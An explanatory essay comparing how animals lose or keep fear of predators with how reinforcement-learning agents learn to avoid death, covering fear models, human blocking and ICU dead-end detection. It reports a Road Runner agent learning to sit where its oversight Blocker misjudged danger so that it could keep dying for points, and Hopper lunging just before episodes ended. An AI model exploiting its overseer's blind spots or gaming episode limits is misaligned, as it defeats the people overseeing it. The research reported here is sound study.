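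In 2003, conservationists moved 64 quolls to two islands without toads. Five years later the islands had about 5,600 quolls, according to Australian Geographic's *Relocated quolls thrive offshore*. Astell Island, which received 45 of the original animals, also had no dingoes or cats.

Biologists began returning quolls from Astell to Kakadu in 2016, after training them to avoid toads. The training used toads too small to be lethal, laced with a chemical that causes nausea. In earlier work, quolls that ate such toads fell ill and afterwards ignored toads. The training in effect gave quolls a warning they could survive, which they did not get in the wild.

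Three weeks after the first release, three quolls were still alive at the site. The Australian Department of Agriculture attributed six deaths to dingoes and four to toads. Nine more trained quolls followed in May 2017, and two survived. Toads apparently killed five of the others and a dingo killed one, and the department halted the releases. By the department's counts, toads killed nine of the released quolls and dingoes seven, although the environmental news site Mongabay reported that the toad training had worked and blamed dingoes for the failure.

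The dingo deaths were more surprising, because quolls on the mainland had lived with dingoes for thousands of years. In *The perils of paradise*, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018) compared wild-caught quolls from the mainland and the island, along with the captive-born young of each. The quolls had to push their snouts through a hole in a box to reach mealworms, and the researchers lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur. The mainland quolls and their young avoided the predators' scents, but the island quolls and their young did not. The island population had been away from predators for only 13 generations, at about one generation a year.

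The captive-born animals are the most informative because none of them had lived among predators, so experience cannot explain why only the mainland young avoided the scents. Jolly and Phillips (2020), in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, conclude that the island population lost its fear through evolution. The comparison doesn't completely rule out parents influencing their young in ways other than through genes, but genetic inheritance is the simplest explanation.

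Such a rapid loss suggests that selection, which had favoured fear while dingoes were killing quolls, was now working against it. Jolly and Phillips think competition for food was responsible. Without predators, the population outgrew its food supply within four years, and quolls that hesitated before feeding lost out to bolder ones. By the replicator equation, wary quolls could fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the population in 13 generations if bold ones left about 40 per cent more offspring per generation.

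Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, tried to restore the fear by shocking captive-born island quolls through the cage floor while the animals foraged near a live dingo or dog. Afterwards the quolls were no better at avoiding dingo scent. The researchers could not tell whether the method had failed or the quolls had lost the ability to learn this fear. Preparedness could explain why quolls learned from nausea after eating but not from shocks near a dingo, though the two procedures differed in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

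Captive-born quolls with mainland parents avoided cat scent without any experience of cats, which have been in Australia for about two centuries at most. This is evidence that innate fear can cover a recently arrived predator. The aversion may have evolved separately in that time. It may also be an aversion to dingoes that extends to cats, especially as the test used fur and the two predators' bedding smells much alike. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

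### Bandicoots, dogs and cats

A comparison of bandicoots in Sydney and Tasmania comes closer to separating ancestral experience from the nature of the predator. Bandicoots are small marsupials that visit gardens at night and dig cone-shaped holes for food. Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, delivered 2,000 questionnaires to homes beside national parks in Sydney and received 227 replies. Of the unpaved yards that bandicoots could enter, 97 had no pets, 52 had only dogs and 36 had only cats.

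Yards with dogs were less likely to have any holes than yards without pets, and had fewer fresh ones. Cats made no detectable difference. Most owners usually kept their pets indoors at night, so the dogs were probably not simply chasing the bandicoots away. Carthey and Banks suggest that Sydney's bandicoots have come to avoid dogs over thousands of years of living with dingoes, but have not lived with cats for long enough to avoid them too.

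Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so Frank and colleagues could test this explanation there. If it is correct, Tasmanian bandicoots should not avoid dogs, even though they have lived with them for about 200 years. Among 548 residents in and around Hobart, those with dogs had almost the same odds of seeing bandicoots in their yards as those without (odds ratio 1.05, margin of error 0.68 to 1.62). Cats made no clear difference either. Both pets were a threat, since 14 residents reported that dogs had killed bandicoots and 10 reported that cats had.

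The contrast between the cities is weaker than it looks, because the surveys measured different things. The Hobart survey covered sightings and droppings but not holes, because other animals make similar ones. In Sydney, dogs reduced the number of holes but had no detectable effect on sightings. A Hobart survey of holes might therefore have found some avoidance.

Even if the dingo explanation is right, fear transferred only between two forms of the same species that smell alike. Evolving with devils and quolls did not lead Tasmanian bandicoots to avoid dogs. Frank and colleagues mention an even narrower case, in which skinks on Pacific islands respond to the smell of the Pacific rat, which has lived with them for thousands of years, but not to that of the ship rat, a closely related species that arrived less than 300 years ago.

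Whether an innate fear transfers to a new predator can also depend on which sense the animal uses. Tammar wallabies from populations that had lived without mammalian predators for 9,500 years tried to escape from stuffed foxes but did not respond to fox odour. A fox may look enough like the wallabies' ancestral predators to alarm them but smell unlike anything their ancestors knew. The old fear therefore helps a wallaby only if it sees the fox in time.

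### What keeps wariness alive

The loss of fear on Astell Island was unusually fast. California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years of separation, according to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, a study of island snakes and the animals that prey on them. One explanation is that a defence can outlast the danger if keeping it does the animal little harm. The ability to recognise rattlesnakes doesn't hurt a squirrel when there are none around, but a quoll goes hungry if it hesitates at every meal.

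Another explanation, the multipredator hypothesis, is that one predator can maintain defences that also work against others. *What Need for Speed?* (2025) gives an example in island lizards, which sprinted fastest on islands with predatory mammals, slowest on islands with no predators, and at speeds in between where only other kinds of predator were present. Running away works against many attackers, so it depends less than scent recognition does on predators resembling one another.

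Woylies, marsupials that weigh a little over a kilogram, provide a comparison more like the one with quolls. In *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024) studied woylies in two fenced havens in Western Australia and in nearby forests. One haven had no mammalian predators. The other excluded cats and foxes but contained western quolls, larger relatives of the northern quoll. The researchers buried peanuts at feeding stations, placed a piece of fox tail at some stations and filmed the woylies that came.

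Woylies in the predator-free haven ate more of the peanuts than those outside, whether or not the station smelled of fox, and were calmer when people handled them. They also weighed less, averaging 1,225 grams against 1,440 outside. The researchers found no difference in behaviour between woylies outside and those in the haven with western quolls, a native predator. The quolls may therefore have preserved a general wariness that remained useful against foxes. The evidence is only suggestive, because there was one haven of each kind. The haven with quolls was also six years newer, which gave its woylies less time to lose their caution.

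In *Reintroducing native predators improves antipredator responses in naïve prey*, Stepkovitch, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2024) tested whether reintroducing a native predator can also make prey wary of an introduced one. They worked at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in South Australia. Western quolls were reintroduced to parts of the reserve from 2014 onwards, and an electrified fence kept them out of another part. The researchers compared burrowing bettongs, close relatives of the woylie, on the two sides of this fence. They also compared spinifex hopping mice on both sides with mice outside the reserve, where cats lived. The tests included placing a stuffed quoll, cat or rabbit, or a plastic bucket as a control, three metres from food.

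Bettongs that lived with quolls spent less of their time feeding with their heads down, but they did not distinguish predators from rabbits or harmless objects by sight or smell. The mice that lived with quolls, however, became warier near stuffed quolls, and those that lived with cats became warier only near stuffed cats. Stepkovitch and colleagues conclude that living with quolls, the native predator, improved general defences, but that the evidence that it improved responses to cats was weak.

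General wariness and recognition of a particular predator thus seem to transfer differently to new dangers. A bettong that often looks up has a better chance of noticing any approaching animal, including one it doesn't know is dangerous. The researchers measured how close a person could walk to a bettong before it fled, but they did not test whether bettongs could escape a live predator. The study also doesn't separate evolution from learning. Bettong generations last about three years, so many of the animals probably became warier through their own encounters with quolls.

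### Adaptation at the expense of individuals

Katherine Moseby, a conservation ecologist and co-founder of the Arid Recovery reserve, wants to make prey less naive by letting a small number of cats, an introduced predator, live among protected animals, so that the wariest survive and pass on their traits. In 2014, researchers at the reserve moved 47 bilbies, which are burrowing marsupials, into a large paddock with five feral cats. The bilby population grew over the next two years, and after about three years the animals were spending more time under cover than bilbies living without cats.

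In 2017, the researchers released some of these bilbies into a paddock with more cats, together with bilbies that had never lived with any. After 40 days, 67 per cent of the experienced bilbies were alive, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of the others, Mongabay reported. The population's survival had improved considerably, whether through selection, learning or both, but a third of the experienced bilbies still died, even though they already knew the predator.

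The bandicoots' avoidance of dogs gives a similarly favourable picture of adaptation, because it leaves out the species that did not adapt. Dingoes may have helped drive the Tasmanian devil and the thylacine, a large striped marsupial predator, to extinction on the Australian mainland. Biologists who now study how mainland animals respond to dogs can observe only species that survived the dingo's arrival, so prey look better at coping with new predators than they were when the predators first appeared.

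Some populations die out before they can adapt to a new predator. Burrowing bettongs once lived across much of mainland Australia, but by the 1990s the only wild ones left were on three islands, where they had probably been without mammalian predators for at least 6,000 years. They have done well in fenced reserves on the mainland, but every attempt to establish them outside fences has failed. Selection can adapt a population to a new predator only if enough animals survive the first encounters. To survive, those animals have to rely on dispositions that evolved in response to other dangers and on what they can learn in time.

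## How simulated and recorded episodes turn deaths into caution

A death affects natural selection only through the offspring that the animal didn't have. A training algorithm can learn much more from a death, because it keeps a record of what the agent did beforehand. In simulation, an agent can also die thousands of times, which takes very few resources.

### How a loss travels backwards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 if it comes one step later and about 0.37 if a hundred steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

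After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action towards a target, which comes from the Bellman equation:

target = r + γ v(s′)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, γ is the discount factor, and v(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent has reached. If that state is terminal, v(s′) is zero because no reward can follow, so the target is r alone.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and the algorithm starts by valuing every action at 100. Three oily squares lie in front of a staircase, and if the robot steps onto the first, it slides across all three and falls. The slide off the third square leads to a terminal state, so its target is 1 instead of 100. For simplicity, suppose the algorithm adopts each target in full. The first fall lowers only the third square's value, because the algorithm updated the earlier steps while it still valued the squares ahead at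 100. The second fall lowers the second square to 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and the third lowers the first square to 2.97. After the fourth fall, the algorithm values stepping onto the oil at 3.94 and staying on the dry floor at 100, so the robot stays on the dry floor.

The training algorithm did this learning, not the robots that fell. Many algorithms also store the steps that led to a fall and reuse them, so they can learn as much from one fall as they otherwise would from four.

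In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. The loss therefore stops travelling backwards when it reaches a state with a safe way out, here the dry floor. This lets the algorithm identify the last moment at which the robot could have saved itself, which natural selection cannot do.

### What a death costs

An agent trained this way doesn't avoid death at any price. Suppose a safe action pays 1 per step, so that taking it forever is worth 100. A risky action pays 5 but kills the agent with probability p at each step. If the agent always takes the risky action, its expected total is:

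V = 5 / (1 − 0.99(1 − p))

If p is 0.1, V is about 46, and the agent chooses the safe action. If p is 0.03, V is about 126, and the agent chooses the risky action, although it will survive only about 33 steps on average. The two actions are equally good when p is about 0.04.

More training would not change this choice, because the agent has already estimated the risk correctly. If it dies, it loses the rewards it would otherwise have earned, but a large enough reward for taking the risk can outweigh that loss. Engineers can add a penalty for dying, but a still larger reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

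How much an agent loses by dying also depends on where the engineers set zero on the reward scale. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every course of action by 100 and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If the agent can die, the same addition can change its behaviour, because it stops receiving the extra reward when it dies.

| Reward per step | Safe action | Risky action, 10% chance of death | Risky action, 3% chance of death |
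|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1, risky 5 | 100 | 46 | 126 |
| Safe 2, risky 6 | 200 | 55 | 151 |
| Every step costs 1 | −100 | −9 | −25 |

Adding 1 to every reward makes the agent stop taking the 3 per cent risk, because it raises the value by 100 for an agent that lives forever but by only about 25 for one that keeps taking the risk. If every step carries a penalty of 1, the most dangerous action is the best of the three, and an action that ended the episode at once would be better still, with a value of −1.

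Martin and colleagues prove a similar result for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive expected total reward, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

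This complicates the reply from many lives. Two training runs with exactly the same deaths could produce one cautious agent and one reckless one if the engineers chose different rewards.

### Time limits are not deaths

Many simulated episodes end only because time has run out. Engineers use time limits to restart the agent often and expose it to a variety of situations. Suppose a robot is standing safely on the landing when an episode ends at step 1,000. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a terminal state gives the robot's last action a target of 1 instead of 100. When the robot stands in the same place earlier in an episode, the target is about 100. The algorithm's estimate falls between the two, so it undervalues a safe position.

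In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues called this a common mistake. If the real task has no time limit, they argued, the algorithm should set the value of the last state to zero only when the environment itself ended the episode. At a time limit, it should use the state's estimated value, as it would after any other step. They tested the correction on several tasks, including one in which an agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. With the correction, the agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reported significant improvements from the same correction, especially for simulated bodies that often reached the time limit.

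Some tasks do end at a fixed time, and in those the agent needs to know how much time is left. But an agent with this knowledge has less reason to avoid death as the end approaches. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit. If it waits, it has a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place. If it overtakes, it has an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the episode. With one place and one step to go, overtaking is better, because the episode is about to end anyway and a crash is no worse than failing to move up.

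Hopper learned something similar when it knew the remaining time. Just before the end, it threw itself forward to gain distance. The episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward, but a deployed robot would suffer the consequences of falling.

### Forgetting what kills

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops producing new data about it. This does no harm if the algorithm keeps a table with a separate estimate for every situation, because the low value of the oily squares stays in the table. But realistic tasks have too many situations for a table, so engineers use neural networks. A network uses the same parameters for many situations, so training on one can change its estimates for others.

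In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) showed how this leads to repeated deaths. They studied deep Q-networks, an early method that combined Q-learning with neural networks. In a simple game called Adventure Seeker, the player stands on a slope that rises to the right, gets more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes past either end. It can only step left or right, and each step varies slightly at random. A good player climbs until it is near the top and then steps back.

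The network quickly learned to do this. As training went on, however, falls made up a shrinking part of its data, and in nearly all the rest, higher was better. Eventually the network moved the player right from every position, and the player fell again. Large penalties for falling did not solve the problem, because they had no effect once the falls had dropped out of the stored data. Lipton and colleagues compared this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians from time to time to keep avoiding them.

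Their remedy was a second network, which they called a fear model. It estimated the probability that a state would lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each death, the algorithm stored the last few states as dangerous examples and the episode's earlier states as safe ones. It drew half of the fear model's training data from each group, so dangerous examples never became rare in training, however seldom the agent died. The algorithm reduced the value of each action in proportion to the fear model's output for the state that followed.

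In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, results depended on how early the warning came. Lipton and colleagues first used a short warning period, and in the unsuccessful runs the fear model raised the alarm only in the last five moves before the pole fell, too late for the agent to save it. A robot warned only once it is on the oil has the same problem. They then extended the warning period to 20 moves.

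The results on Atari video games were more mixed. The fear model raised scores in all three games tested and reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspected that it had found a way of playing in which extra points made up for extra deaths. If so, the penalty added by the fear model was too small to outweigh those points.

They also proved a limit on how much fear can lower the average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, λ is the largest penalty it can impose, and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε. The reduction is then at most λε. For example, if λ is 0.5 and ε is 1 per cent, the average reward falls by at most 0.005. The guarantee is weaker where the best opportunities lie close to the danger, because ε is then large.

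A fear model preserves data from past deaths, but the agent still has to die before there are any dangerous examples to store. The engineers also have to be able to recognise a catastrophe when it happens.

### Human blocking

An agent can learn without dying at all only if it gets its information about danger from someone else. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee a learning agent in three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, the person watched every frame. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play.

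The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The person could prevent all of these at the last moment, so they needed to recognise danger but didn't need any skill at the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well with no catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 in each game for agents without oversight. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden area.

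For comparison, the researchers penalized other agents for catastrophes without blocking them. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped having them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a blocked Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move. Under normal training it made about 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when they switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its preferred action. Most of the attempts therefore seem to have come from continued learning, which is strong evidence of forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

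Road Runner was harder. The agent could earn more points by dying at a particular moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored better than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most of these deaths at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

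The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. But an agent that gains reward by dying will tend to find any situations its guardian still misjudges, and it can spend most of its time in them, even if a cautious agent might never have encountered them.

Human time was the other limitation. Saunders and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the time needed to judge one observation by the number of catastrophic examples needed and the number of observations per catastrophic example. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or about four and a half hours. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, so collecting 120 examples from it would have taken about 110 days. Supervising a safer agent this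 way therefore takes more human time, because the person has to judge more observations to find each catastrophic example.

### Fear from shown examples

Young animals can learn a fear by watching a frightened parent. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to give an artificial agent a similar ability. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and earns a reward only if it reaches a goal. A fatal step ends the episode without a penalty, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps.

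The researchers prepared 38 short sequences of images in which an agent approached the fatal area and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. A network with memory learned to distinguish them. While the agent explored, this network compared the agent's last few views with the stored examples and imposed a penalty if those views looked dangerous enough. The researchers varied the threshold for the penalty and compared the method with an earlier one that learned from single images.

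| Method | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear from single images | 61 |
| Fear from sequences, low threshold | 129 |
| Fear from sequences, middle threshold | 135 |
| Fear from sequences, high threshold | 108 |

With a low or middle threshold, the agents lasted 12 to 18 per cent longer than agents without fear. But average task reward was close to zero for every method in the table. The best was 0.082, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that had access to an expert policy. Since the agents rarely reached the goal, most of the episodes that ended early must have ended in death, so the examples delayed deaths in training but did not come close to replacing them.

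Agents that learned fear from single images died about twice as fast as agents with no fear. Their fear never switched off completely, and it subtracted about half a point per step on average. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this penalty for staying alive made ending the episode the best option. This is the case in the last row of the reward table, where an agent that suffers at every step does better by dying. A fear signal has to be close to zero when the agent is safe, or it can encourage the deaths it is meant to prevent.

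### Dead ends in hospital records

Doctors can't let an algorithm experiment on patients to find out which treatments kill them. But hospitals already have records of many deaths, and an algorithm can use each patient's stay as an episode.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 19,611 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. For every four hours of a stay, the data contained 44 measurements and the doctors' choice among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

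Fatemi and colleagues defined a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The robot on the oil is also in a dead end, because its fall becomes certain several steps before it happens. To find such states, the researchers used the Bellman equation with a reward of −1 for death, zero for everything else and no discounting. The value of a treatment, Q, then lies between −1 and 0, and −Q is the probability that the patient will die if doctors give that treatment and make the best choices afterwards. Comfort and saved money cannot offset a death because they carry no reward.

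From this they derived a rule for avoiding dangerous treatments, which is to choose each one with a probability of at most 1 + Q. If a treatment has a value of −0.8, doctors should choose it no more than 20 per cent of the time. Avoiding dangerous treatments is a less ambitious goal than finding the best one, and it suits limited data better because records can show that a treatment usually ends badly even if they don't show what would have worked.

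A second network estimated the chance of recovery, and the researchers raised a warning when both estimates were unfavourable. They tested the method on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died, none of whom were in the training data. Warnings lasting more than eight hours occurred in 32.6 per cent of the patients who died and 0.5 per cent of the survivors.

Early warnings were less reliable than their low error rate suggests. Up to 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as being in a dead end. It also wrongly identified 0.2 per cent of the survivors. If these rates apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived, so roughly two in five of those it classed as beyond saving survived. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method to withhold treatment.

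They also found that doctors had often given treatments that the networks rated well below the best available ones, and suggested that some patients entered dead ends as a result. This gap is only the networks' estimate, since nobody knows how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment. The records also count patients as dying when doctors disconnected their life support or when the patients asked for treatment to stop. Some of the signs that the algorithm learned to treat as fatal may only be signs that led people to stop treatment.

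Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the method more pessimistic. The original version used the average outcome expected after each treatment. Theirs estimated the whole range of possible outcomes and averaged only the worst part, such as the worst tenth. They also lowered the estimates for treatments that the data did not cover, whose outcomes networks tend to overestimate.

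Among 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died, the new version gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average than the original. This alone is weak evidence that it assesses risk better, because warnings also came earlier for survivors, as they would from any method that warns more readily. A better measure is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen patient who died as at greater risk than a randomly chosen survivor. This rose from 0.66 to 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Lowering the estimates for poorly covered treatments was enough to raise it to 0.77.

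In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives on data from 47,144 intensive care stays. One policy aimed only to reduce pain. The other also received a penalty, with ten times the weight of the pain score, if the patient died within 30 days of discharge. Under the first policy's objective, a treatment that relieved pain but killed the patient a week after discharge would count as a success, because the death would come after the episode ended.

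The researchers then measured how closely doctors' doses matched each policy's recommendations for patients whose data had not been used to train either policy. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with slightly higher mortality (a correlation of 0.12). Closer agreement with the policy that penalised death was associated with lower mortality (−0.32) and less pain. The policies differed most for patients with several other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids, while the other recommended fewer opioids and more of the sedative propofol.

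These correlations don't show that either policy would prevent or cause deaths. The pain-only policy's recommendations resembled the doses that doctors tended to give patients with more illnesses, and those patients are more likely to die on any treatment. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their results preliminary for this reason. The records contain tens of thousands of stays but only one course of treatment for each, whereas a simulator could have returned the patient to the same state and tried the other dose.

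## Populations of artificial agents and the evolution of their rewards

Engineers sometimes train many agents in parallel and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones. Such a population seems well suited to passing on lessons from death because it combines selection among agents with detailed learning within each one. Agents in a group can also warn one another directly, as deployed copies of a program do if they share incident records, but population training usually only compares the agents' scores.

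### Copying the better agent

That method is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. A training run depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network. Good settings are hard to guess and may change as training goes on. The method therefore starts a population of agents with different settings and repeats four steps:

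1. Each agent trains for a while with its own settings.
2. The algorithm scores each agent, for example by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. Each agent in the bottom fifth copies the network and settings of a randomly chosen agent in the top fifth.
4. The algorithm multiplies each of the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

In experiments on games, Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 agents, which trained for 1 million to 10 million steps between comparisons. On 15 levels of a three-dimensional game environment, a population of 40 reached 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent for 40 agents with random settings and no copying.

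Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, show that the mix of settings in a very large population follows the replicator equation with an added mutation term, provided that learning is fast and selection is weak. Fitness here is whatever score the engineers chose. An agent disappears from the population because its score is low, whether or not it ever died in its world.

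In a hypothetical population of staircase robots, one robot keeps well back from the edge and scores 100 in every episode. Another cuts the corner and scores 130, except in one episode out of ten, when it falls halfway through and scores 65. The second robot averages 123.5, so it ranks above the first despite its falls, and others are more likely to copy it.

Rare deaths may not affect the ranking. If a habit kills a robot once in 1,000 episodes, the chance that its last ten episodes include a death is only 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of comparisons the habit appears safe, and it will spread if it saves time.

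The reinforcement learning algorithm still learns from each robot's falls, as it would without a population. But copying can erase what a robot has learned. A robot may have a low score because it kept falling in one corner of the building, and its network may only just have learned to avoid that corner. When the robot copies the network of a higher-scoring robot, it loses this lesson, and the other robot may never have been to that corner.

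Frequent comparisons also favour quick gains. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found that populations can become trapped in mediocre solutions because the algorithm keeps copying whichever agents are ahead. Repeated copying also makes the agents nearly identical, which leaves few differences for later comparisons to act on. The researchers divided 32 agents into four groups compared at different intervals, the longest being 50 million steps. If an agent in a faster group fell behind one in a slower group, it could copy the slower group's solution. This improved long-term scores in simulated control tasks. A longer interval would also help with a danger that is slow to strike, provided that the danger lowers the score when it does.

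Recent systems still select by score. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains policies for robot dexterity, ranks them by how often they succeed at the task. A policy in the bottom 40 per cent copies a better one only if it also scores well below the best.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used the method for the later training of a language model, in which it earns rewards for answers that a program can check. This training sometimes collapses, and a collapsed model may not recover however long training continues. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately started eight models with poor settings. Towards the end of training, the models' average accuracy on a set of puzzles was 40.9 per cent without copying, 70.1 per cent with copying alone, and 76.4 per cent with both copying and changes to the settings.

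A collapsed model can never learn again, so in this case the population benefited from a kind of data about death. This was possible because a collapse sharply lowers a model's score and the other models survive it. The population kept the settings that had worked, but random changes could still bring back the ones that had failed.

### Evolving a reward for winning

In population-based training, an agent can inherit rewards as well as a network and its settings. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let a population of 30 agents evolve their own rewards. The agents played capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags within five minutes. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. Being tagged is the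 closest thing to death in this game, although the player soon returns and can learn from it.

Agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. One reason is that a game lasts 4,500 steps, and with the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, a win that far ahead is worth practically nothing at the start. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or receiving a tag. Training then had two objectives:

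inner objective = expected sum of γ^t w(ρ_t) over the game

outer objective = probability that the agent's team wins

Here ρ_t is the event at step t, w(ρ_t) is the agent's internal reward for it, and γ is the discount factor. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network to increase its internal rewards, while population-based training adjusted the rewards to increase the agent's chance of winning. The algorithm regularly estimated how likely one agent was to beat another. If the estimate was below 70 per cent, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, rewards and settings. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent.

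Over about 450,000 games, the agents' reward for tagging an opponent and their penalty for losing a flag both doubled, while the reward for picking up a flag shrank. On maps new to both sides, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players.

The researchers gave receiving a tag a negative reward from the start, with a random size between 0.1 and 10, so the population didn't discover that being tagged is bad. Each change multiplied the reward by 0.8 or 1.2, so it could never become positive, though ten reductions in a row would shrink it to about 11 per cent of its original size. Evolution could determine only the size of the penalty, and a large penalty would spread only if it helped agents win games. If reckless players captured more flags than they lost through tags, the penalty would tend to shrink.

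### Two levels of learning

Capture the flag is a clear example of an outer process that sets the rewards for inner learners. An outer process can also set an inner learner's initial network weights, which is one form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe the general procedure in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The outer level draws many related tasks from one family. An inner learner starts each task with the same general knowledge, φ, and adapts to the task from a few examples or attempts. The outer level then changes φ to improve the average result after adaptation. For example, a robot could train in hundreds of simulated buildings to acquire starting weights that let it learn its way around any new building in five attempts.

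This helps with danger only if the outer level counts what happens during those five attempts. If it scores only the robot's performance afterwards, a good strategy might be to step off every edge in the first attempt to find out which drops are fatal. A deployed robot that did this would not get a second attempt. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that in reinforcement learning, the outer objective has to include the total reward the agent collects. Deaths during adaptation then lower the score, but as in ordinary training, a large enough reward can offset them.

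Natural selection also produces rewards, such as pain. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) asked what reward would match evolutionary success exactly enough for learning alone to suffice. They gave each simulated agent a set of genes. At every step, an agent received a reward equal to the number of living agents, including itself, with each weighted by the fraction of genes the two shared. An agent with five living, genetically identical relatives therefore received 6 per step.

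Although no reward normally follows a terminal state, Abrantes and colleagues gave a dying agent one last reward for all the copies of its genes that would exist after its death, with later copies counting for less. Suppose the agent in the example dies and leaves enough food for one extra relative to be born at once. There are still six copies of its genes, so it loses nothing by dying. If it leaves enough food for two, it gains.

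The agents lived in a grid world where they had to eat to survive and could kill others to take half their food. At first they attacked everyone, including relatives. Later they learned to spare their relatives, and their average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them. The population grew, but the average lifespan fell. So even a reward that closely matches evolutionary success doesn't make an agent avoid death in every situation.

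### A simulation of evolving fear

Abrantes and colleagues wrote their reward by hand, whereas Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let rewards evolve through births and deaths, without using a score to decide which agents survived. Their simulation also reproduces the single-lifetime problem exactly. Each animal begins with a random neural network and learns by reinforcement during its life. When it dies, its network disappears, so it can't learn from being eaten by a predator. Its offspring inherit only four numbers, which determine what they find rewarding.

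The prey and predators are discs that move around a walled square. Prey eat food items, which appear at random places at a rate of one every two steps, up to a maximum of 600. The rules for energy, death and birth replace the score:

- **Energy.** Prey gain 1 unit from each food item and predators gain 60 per cent of the energy of any prey they eat. Both lose energy all the time, and more when they move.
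- **Death.** An animal dies if its energy falls below zero, and prey also die when a predator catches them. Any animal can die at random too, with a risk that rises with age and low energy. For prey, the risk climbs steeply below about 15 units.
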